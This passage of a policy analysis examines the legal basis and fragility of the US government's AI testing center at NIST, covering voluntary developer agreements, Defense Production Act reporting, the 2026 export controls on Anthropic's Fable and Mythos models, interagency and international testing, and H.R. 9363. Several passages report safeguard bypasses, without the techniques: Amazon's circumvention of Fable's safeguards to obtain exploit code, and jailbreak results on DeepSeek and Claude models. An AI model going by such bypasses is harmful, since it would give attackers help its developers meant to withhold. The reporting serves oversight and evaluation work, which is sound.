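The record since 2024 offers some support for the view that signed agreements make testing more stable. The relationships with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted the revocation of Executive Order 14110, two changes to the office's name and several changes of director. The number of developers with announced agreements rose from two to five under an administration that had dropped "safety" from the office's name. The partnership that Scale announced in February 2025 also survived both name changes, and produced its first benchmark after 20 months.

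A standing agreement also saves time, whether or not a court would enforce it. If a developer plans to release a model in three weeks and its lawyers need two weeks to negotiate confidentiality, computer security and access for other agencies, the testers have one week left. If those terms are already settled, the testers can start almost at once.

Both the companies and the government could probably have stopped taking part at any point. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes leading companies as working with the center "on a voluntary basis" for support in evaluating their most capable models. That language fits a service that a company can decline. A developer could also keep its agreement but make it much less useful, for example by giving the center access only two days before release, or only to a version with all its safeguards in place. Without the text of the agreements,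 outsiders cannot tell whether either would be a breach.

Two companies were willing to continue under a president with different priorities, but the government got the original terms changed within 21 months of signing. The companies may have accepted the changes because they valued the testing, or because they did not want a quarrel with an administration that could hurt them in other ways.

The agreements seem to have made testing easier to continue but not much harder to stop. Two years of repeated tests are better evidence of stability than the signed agreements are, because both sides could have left and evidently had reasons to stay. Those reasons could change quickly. In mid-2026 the center appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the company took it offline under export controls, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's agreement with the center protected the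 company from those controls.

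## Compulsory powers held elsewhere in the government

The controls on Anthropic's models came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. BIS licenses exports of sensitive technology and surveys industries that matter to national defense. Companies must answer its surveys, and they can face criminal penalties for exporting without a required license. The institute never had powers like these, because NIST's statutes don't let it compel AI developers. BIS has used both powers on AI developers, the first under Biden and the second under Trump.

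### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry toward military needs. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to carry out the act. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly used it for one-time surveys of defense-related industries. BIS last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 review of powers the government could use without new legislation.

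In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, Biden told Commerce to require ongoing reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or planned to. The companies had to describe their training runs and security measures, say who held each model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and share the results of red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

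Owners of large computing clusters had to report too, if a cluster could perform 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough internal connections. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the main model threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training is slower. At 40% of the maximum speed, the same run would take about 29 days.

Commerce said companies would have to start reporting by 29 January 2024. BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). By September, BIS had received the first responses from major developers and computing providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

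On 9 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would require companies to make these reports every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. BIS kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since.

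The revocation ended Biden's instruction to collect the reports but left in place section 705 and the separate 2012 order that delegated the power to Commerce. A later administration could therefore send out another survey if Congress had kept the act in force; the 2018 renewal ran only to September 2025. Trump had not invoked the act against AI developers by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

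### Whether the act reached that far

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists doubted that the reporting scheme was legal. They argued that the Defense Production Act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found both arguments weak, because a duty to report does not restrict what a company makes and Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of "national defense."

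The critics' historical argument was stronger. BIS had used section 705 for occasional surveys, but Biden wanted reports indefinitely. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected even to collecting ordinary industrial data this way in peacetime.

A critic could also have argued that the reports had too little to do with production. A survey of ball-bearing makers helps the president judge whether the country can build enough aircraft, while a red-team report shows whether a chatbot can help a novice grow a virus. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it needed the information to ensure that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability," which sounds more like product regulation than industrial planning. BIS could have replied that the armed forces and their suppliers will depend on these models, and so need models that an enemy can't manipulate. That is a good argument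 for reports on security, but a weaker one for tests of the information a model can provide about pathogens. Nobody had sued by the time the Institute for Law & AI published its survey, and after the revocation there was little left to challenge in court.

Companies sent the reports to BIS, and it is unclear whether the AI Safety Institute ever saw them. The order directed NIST to write the red-teaming guidance that companies would follow in the tests they reported, so NIST could have shaped the reports without receiving them. But the guidance was still a draft when Trump revoked the order, so it had little influence on the reports.

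Section 705 also makes it a crime to disclose information that a company has asked to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. This does not clearly stop one Commerce office from showing a report to another, but it gave BIS a reason to be careful. Even a shared report would not have let the institute test a model itself.

### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

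Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners working on cyberdefense.

On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. BIS can send such a letter without public comment, and it takes effect immediately. BIS had used one in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China and Russia.

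Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees in the United States. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to act (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

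Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

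Both were open to challenge. Anthropic's customers use the model over the internet without receiving a copy, and BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. The military intelligence regulation covers particular countries, but the license requirement applied to foreigners from every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found nothing new in Commerce sending such a letter but called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

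The government had a reasonable factual case, because a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws would clearly interest a foreign intelligence service. But that does not mean that remote access is an export, and BIS's own past advice makes this objection hard to answer.

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside, then dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Another challenger would probably have to show that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual law on judicial review of agencies.

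Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

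In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the license requirement if the company failed to keep these commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

### What the center's tests had to do with it

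The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Accounts conflict on how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique had led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them, and that every other model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it compared, while the government published no technical evidence.

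The center appears to have tested Fable in the days before the letter, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the model's release. According to Transformer, the test results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, described a larger role for the center when he testified to a House committee in July. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, and when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the center (S&P Global, 2026). His testimony establishes that the assessment was the center's job, but not what the center found or whether it recommended the controls.

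The center's part in ending the restrictions is somewhat clearer. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The center has not published its own account, but if Anthropic has described the researchers' view accurately, it is hard to see how their work could have supported the original decision.

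### The other powers available

Biden and Trump also had compulsory powers available elsewhere in the government. The Institute for Law & AI ranked existing powers by how useful they might be for tracking or licensing advanced AI. The table lists six of them.

| Power | What the government could do | Estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Require reports, or perhaps steer scarce chips to companies that meet conditions | Reasonably likely to be used again |
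| Export controls | Require a license before foreigners get a chip or model | New uses likely soon |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings with foreigners, or make cloud companies identify foreign customers | Already in use for cloud customers |
| Conditions on federal contracts and grants | Require safety measures from companies that want federal money | Reasonably likely |
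| Federal Trade Commission Act | Study the industry, or sue over unfair or deceptive practices | Somewhat likely for tracking, unlikely for licensing |
| Review of foreign investment | Block a foreign purchase of an AI or chip company | Unlikely to be used directly on models |

The estimate for export controls was a good one. The Institute for Law & AI considered whether BIS could tell a developer not to release a model that might help terrorists make biological weapons. It expected the First Amendment to be the main legal obstacle, because courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In 2026 the argument was mostly about remote access, since Anthropic was selling access to its models rather than publishing their weights. The First Amendment would matter more if BIS tried to stop a company from posting a model's weights online.

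The government has also used its buying power against Anthropic, though not in the way the survey envisaged. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which kept contractors from using its AI in their work for the armed forces. The dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses, not about safety testing.

The Institute for Law & AI concluded that existing powers could not support a complete licensing system. That still looks right, even though a letter from Lutnick took two models offline worldwide within hours. He told Anthropic what it could not do, but gave other developers no standard for judging whether their own models might also be restricted.

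### Are the testing agreements still voluntary?

The agreements are legally voluntary. NIST cannot make a developer sign, and in the June 2026 order Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. BIS could have sent its letter even if Anthropic had never had an agreement with the center, so signing one did not create the risk of receiving such a letter. It also did not help Anthropic that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its release, as CEPA, a think tank, noted.

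OpenAI's experience can support this view. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, apparently without receiving a letter like Anthropic's. It released the model widely about two weeks later, and Sam Altman called the process "very productive." The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios.

The opposing view is that a company can hardly refuse a request from a department that has just shut down its competitor's product. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that the government's framework for early access was voluntary "in name only." The organization often criticizes Trump, but Kessler's testimony supports its point. He told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not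 follow the path in the June order. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), written for companies that may have to deal with BIS, also questioned how voluntary the process was.

Whether the agreements were voluntary probably depends on the company and date. Anthropic's and OpenAI's first agreements look voluntary, because they signed them in 2024, before Commerce had restricted any model this way. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced theirs in May 2026, a month before the letter. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* pointed out that this was a day after The New York Times reported that the administration was considering mandatory reviews, but the companies had presumably started negotiating before the report. Anthropic's position changed on 30 June, when Commerce made the company's promise to work with the government one of the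 conditions for staying free of export controls. Anthropic can still refuse a particular test, but it has to consider how Lutnick would respond.

The companies' statements are poor evidence of whether testing was voluntary, since a company under pressure has good reason to sound pleased. Better evidence would come from how BIS treated a developer that refused testing and then released a model as capable as Fable. If BIS did nothing, that would be good evidence that testing was voluntary. If BIS restricted the model, one would need to know whether it had left equally capable models unrestricted because their developers had cooperated.

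Four House members, two from each party, asked for some of this evidence in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They wanted to know whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard and whether it had asked Anthropic to pause or fix the models voluntarily before ordering it to act. An email that mentioned export controls while asking a developer for a signature would be stronger evidence.

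Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion when officials press private companies to suppress speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the official's power over the companies, the wording of her requests, and whether the companies took them as threats. Releasing an AI model may not count as speech, but the same questions would be useful in judging whether requests to AI developers are coercive. BIS clearly has power over the developers, and Kessler came close to stating the threat in public.

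His testimony also gives developers reasons both to work with the center and to stay away from it. Working with it may help them avoid a letter from BIS, but a bad test result could lead to one if BIS relies on the center's assessments.

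## Which activities were fragile and which could continue

Other offices held the compulsory powers, so neither the export controls on Anthropic nor their removal changed what the center could lawfully do. Its work in 2026 still resembled the plan that the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented in June 2024. In her slides (NIST, 2024), she divided the plan into testing, guidance and research, and said testing would focus at first on capabilities that could threaten national security.

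Four questions help to show how well a particular activity could survive a change of president:

1. Does a statute cover it without a presidential order?
2. Does it need a partner's consent?
3. Does it need money set aside for it?
4. Can the executive branch stop it alone?

The first question identifies legal fragility, while the fourth shows whether officials could simply stop doing lawful work.

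For the center, testing a Chinese model that anyone can download is not legally fragile. NIST's statutes cover the measurement, the developer doesn't have to agree, and NIST can pay for the work from its general research account. But Congress has not required the testing, so a secretary of commerce could order the center to stop.

| Activity | Statute without an order? | Partner's consent? | Money set aside? | Can the executive stop it alone? | By December 2026 |
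|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Yes, and Congress requires some | No | No | Only the optional part | Continued, but one major draft stalled |
| Evaluation research | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Continued |
| Pre-deployment testing | Mostly; doubtful for weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Continued, with more developers |
| Tests of foreign models | Mostly | Not if anyone can download the model | No | Yes | Expanded |
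| Research consortium | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Slowed, then restarted with a new purpose |
| TRAINS, the task force on national-security testing | Only for NIST's part | Yes, other agencies' | No, but members can't pool funds | Yes | Grew until at least May 2026; unclear since |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Yes, for technical work | Yes, other governments' | For some projects | Yes | Continued under a new name, with a smaller American role |
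| Help to agencies buying AI | Yes | Yes, the buyer's | Partly | Yes | Little public record |
| Publication of results | Yes | For a developer's secrets | No | Yes, except for reports Congress requires | Mostly stopped |
| Acting as developers' main government contact | No | In practice | No | Yes | Weakened |

Most of the answers on money are "no" because NIST pays for nearly everything from one lump sum, but a shortage can still limit how much of each activity the center does.

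### When Biden's instructions ended

Trump withdrew Biden's instructions in two steps, more than 16 months apart, which makes it easier to tell what depended on them. He revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but his orders that month left open what would happen to Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced that memorandum "and associated guidance." The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the earlier memorandum "outdated."

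Biden's memorandum was therefore formally in force well into Trump's second year, though officials may not have treated it that way. When NIST updated its public list of mandates in March 2026, it left out the memorandum but kept Executive Order 14110, marked as rescinded. Still, the rescission of the memorandum can't explain why any activity stopped before June 2026.

Testing and research continued after both dates. NIST's renamed overview page, updated in September 2026, still lists testing, evaluation and guidelines among the agency's AI work. By August 2026, OpenAI, one of the developers whose consent the center needs, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News.

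Officials let the consortium's work slow down in 2025 and restarted it in 2026, but they had the same legal power in both years.

### The unfinished guidance on misuse

A project can stall even when its legal basis stays intact, as the institute's draft guidance on misuse did. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* gives voluntary recommendations to companies that build large general-purpose models. NIST presented the first draft, dated 26 July 2024, as part of its work under Executive Order 14110, and linked the release to the order's 270-day mark in a bulletin.

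The first draft sets seven objectives for developers. They should anticipate how people might misuse a planned model, plan how to manage those risks, and protect the model from theft. They should then measure the risk, and release the model only once the risk is under control. After release they should watch for misuse and respond to it, and throughout they should tell the public what they are doing. The second draft, of 15 January 2025, added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, and more advice on models that anyone can download.

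Public comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden had told the institute to issue guidance on these risks by 22 April, which left 38 days to finish it. The guidance was to cover how to measure dangerous capabilities, prevent misuse and check that safeguards work. It was also to cover the use of models to harass or impersonate people, which the drafts dealt with less fully.

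No final version appears to have followed. The guidance was more than 13 months late when Trump rescinded the memorandum. During those months NIST had the statutory power to write it, a presidential instruction still formally in force, and a nearly complete text, but it seems to have lacked a senior official who wanted to publish it.

Officials probably thought the instruction no longer had practical force, because Trump had ordered a review of everything done under Executive Order 14110 and had rejected much of Biden's approach. But the same review did not stop NIST from publishing its final guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025. The center also kept writing guidance. In January 2026 it issued a draft on how to run automated benchmark tests of language models, a more technical subject with less connection to the word "safety."

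A later administration could finish the misuse guidance without an order or a new law. It might have to ask for comments again, since models have changed a lot since January 2025. The rescission of "associated guidance" is unlikely to be an obstacle, because the phrase most naturally refers to the framework on military and intelligence uses of AI that the White House issued alongside the memorandum.

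### Published evaluations of Chinese models

Testing of foreign models increased under Trump. NIST released the first major evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, about ten weeks after the Action Plan called for such work. The center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The center also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

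In a third kind of test, the center counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that favor the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often as the American ones. Lutnick presented the whole evaluation as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

The comparison of safeguards was not quite even, because the center ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers but reached the closed American models through their developers' services, where a developer can add further filters. The 94% figure would still be useful to a bank that plans to run DeepSeek's model on its own servers, because the bank would also be using the model without DeepSeek's filters.

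NIST's statutes support the benchmark and jailbreak tests whether or not the Action Plan stays in force. The test of political claims depends more on the plan, though NIST can reasonably say that it measures accuracy. If a later president dropped the plan, the center could keep all three kinds of test and would probably have to defend only the test of political claims. The center went on to evaluate Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in late 2025, and DeepSeek and GLM models in 2026.

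The center had once published unfavorable findings about American models too. In its November 2024 report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it disclosed that publicly available jailbreaks had got past the model's safeguards, according to Brookings. No comparable report on an American company's model appears to have followed the halt in June 2026, although the assessment of GLM-5.2 was published. Apart from the need to protect developers' secrets, NIST has the same power to publish findings on American and Chinese models, so the difference comes from what officials are willing to release.

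### TRAINS and the agencies it depended on

Some tests need knowledge that NIST doesn't have. Its scientists can't write a good test of nuclear weapons knowledge alone, for example, because much of the information is secret and the Energy Department holds it. On 20 November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring together experts who have such knowledge.

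The institute chaired the taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, described its role five weeks later (PNNL, 2024).

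NIST said the task force put into practice the government-wide approach that Biden had directed in his memorandum. But Biden had not told anyone to create a task force, and the members did not need an order from him. NIST's own statutes let it advise other agencies and work for them, and section 1346 of title 31 lets agencies spend their appropriations on interagency groups that do authorized work of common interest.

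A provision that Congress repeats in its yearly spending laws bars agencies from jointly financing an interagency group such as TRAINS unless Congress has specifically approved it. NIST could therefore pay for the meetings, and the NSA could send its own experts, but the members could not pool their money in a shared budget.

Biden's memorandum required all agencies that ran or funded safety tests of AI systems to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. NIST has no statutory power to demand other agencies' test results. Trump's rescission ended this duty on 5 June 2026. This is the clearest case of the center losing a legal advantage rather than officials choosing not to use one.

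By May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. This is good evidence that the task force did not depend on Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked 15 months earlier. Because the memorandum was still in force, it does not show how the task force would manage without the memorandum. There has been no public announcement that TRAINS has closed, and there is no clear evidence of how active it has been since June.

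Trump's new memorandum gives several of its members similar work of their own. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The same officials and the Energy Department were to form partnerships with willing companies, and these could include joint red-teaming. Trump did not address the memorandum to the secretary of commerce.

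These agencies can still cooperate with the center, because the memorandum preserves their legal authority. But an NSA manager with two available experts now has a presidential instruction to use them on the agency's own project, and only an invitation to send them to a group that NIST chairs.

The center's help to agencies that buy AI also depends on other agencies. Biden left them free to test systems before buying them, and said the institute was not responsible for judging whether a system suited a national-security use. In the Action Plan, the White House recommended that NIST publish guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations. NIST's general power to advise the government covers this work, and the Technology Modernization Fund award provided money for it. Agencies can ignore the center's advice and run their own tests, or none, unless the White House budget office requires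 otherwise.

### The international network

The institute launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on the day it announced TRAINS. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. They agreed on a mission statement and reported a first joint test, in which several members ran the same kinds of questions on Llama 3.1, a downloadable model from Meta. Small differences in method can change a model's score, so repeating a test in several countries helps show which results to trust.

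The network had no common budget. A summary by SIIA, a software industry association, lists $7.2 million over four years from South Korea for research on synthetic content and $3.8 million from the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) for AI safety work in partner countries. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. It is unclear how much of the $3.8 million USAID had spent by then. NIST could not easily have replaced that money, because Congress funds NIST for research, not foreign aid.

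The mission statement was not a treaty, and the Senate did not vote on it. Whether an international document binds the United States depends mainly on whether the parties intended it to, but also, under State Department regulations, on how specific and important the commitments are. A general promise to cooperate on research would rarely be binding. NIST could take part because its organic statute lets it work with foreign governments on standards and testing.

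Since September 2023, the Case-Zablocki Act, a 1972 law on reporting international agreements, has also covered certain nonbinding documents. The secretary of state must send Congress the text of any that could reasonably have a significant effect on foreign policy, and any that the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. A mission statement about testing methods might not meet the first condition. Even if it did, the law would only require reporting it, and an administration can leave a nonbinding arrangement without permission from Congress or the other members.

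The United States reduced its role in the international network without formally leaving it or changing any American law. In February 2025 Reuters reported that the American delegation to an AI summit in Paris would not include the institute's staff. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name fits NIST's statutes at least as well as the old one, since Congress founded the agency to work on measurement.

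Technical work with Britain alone held up better. The center and the British institute were still testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems together in 2025. This joint testing needs the consent of the developer and both governments, and the White House may since have limited what a developer can agree to. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked whether the administration's unpublished framework for early access prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer might have to choose between joining the American framework and letting Britain test a model before release, even though both are formally voluntary.

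### The main contact for developers

The center's most fragile activity was serving as developers' main contact in the government. Biden assigned it this role in his memorandum, and Lutnick repeated the assignment when he renamed the institute. No statute gives NIST the role or requires other agencies to respect it.

The role weakened in the first week of June 2026. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, left the center out of its framework for early access to models. Three days later, he rescinded the memorandum that had made the institute the main contact.

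Lutnick's designation remains, but a secretary of commerce can't tell the NSA or the Treasury to approach developers through NIST. In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, his name for the White House's AI task force, to coordinate federal policy and deal with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). A developer with a new model may now have to talk to several offices.

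A company could then show each agency only the part of a model that the agency asks about. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that voluntary reviews also leave gaps if major developers decline, if the government covers too few models, or if it has too little time to find the risks. Better coordination would help only with the last two problems.

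### What H.R. 9363 would change

The bill to codify the center, H.R. 9363, helps show what existing law lacks. The table compares current law with the version in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

| Subject | Law in December 2026 | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| The office | The secretary can close it | The secretary must establish it at NIST within 60 days |
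| Testing | Optional | The center must evaluate American and foreign-adversary systems |
| Weapons risks | NIST relies on general wording | Names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Authorized funds | Expired in September 2025 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 |
| Publication of evaluations | Optional | Optional |
| Work with foreign counterparts | Optional | Optional, and not with adversaries |
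| Access to developers' models | By consent | By consent |
| Moving the center out of NIST | Congress has asked for no study | The secretary may study it |

The committee approved the bill on 25 June 2026, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it by 5 December. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They could also try to attach it to a larger bill, as Congress did with the National AI Initiative Act in 2020.

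The duty to establish the center would be the bill's most visible change, but the duty to evaluate models could matter more. Under the bill, a director who stopped all testing would break the law, which is not the case today. However, the bill sets no number of tests and no deadline for them, so a reluctant director could evaluate one American model and one Chinese model a year and claim to have complied.

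The list of functions would also settle most of the doubt about whether NIST may test a model for weapons-related capabilities. The center would have to set up a process for voluntary agreements to evaluate the risks from such capabilities, in classified or unclassified settings. It would also have to compare American AI capabilities with those of foreign adversaries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). Both kinds of work are now among the hardest to fit under NIST's statutes.

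The bill would authorize twice the center's current allocation. Transformer attributed the figure to a House rule that bars bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, told the publication that the center could then do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more." The bill would also let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal rules on appointments and pay. Obernolte proposed removing that limit but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call.

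All of this would end five years after the bill became law. If a president signed it in March 2027, it would expire in March 2032, about halfway through the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. The center could still operate lawfully under NIST's older statutes, but the secretary would again be able to close it. Opponents might also argue that Congress had meant the office to be temporary.

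The bill would strengthen the center's position somewhat. The White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. That might have given the center a place in the June 2026 framework. But presidents have often treated such provisions as advice, arguing that they may choose whom to consult. The secretary could still dismiss a director who sent unwelcome recommendations.

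The bill would not restore the center's claim to other agencies' test results. It would require the director to consult the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the intelligence agencies, but would not require them to share anything. It does not mention TRAINS or make the center the main contact for developers.

The bill also would not reverse the halt to publication, because it provides only that the director "may" publish an evaluation, which NIST's statutes already allow. Commerce would have to send two congressional committees a yearly report on the center's budget and goals and on AI capabilities in the United States and its adversaries, but the report would not have to include any particular model's results.

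Developers would get stronger protection than they have now. Information they gave the center would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate their related activities. If this had been law in June 2026, Lutnick probably could not have based the export controls on anything Anthropic had told the center, although he could still have relied on Amazon's findings. It is less clear whether the protection would cover results the center's own staff produced by testing a company's model. If it did, the Commerce Department might be unable to restrict exports on the basis of a serious danger the center had found.

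The bill states that it gives the director no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. A broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would move the center out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI models. Leading developers would have to hire one of these auditors, but Transformer noted that they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.
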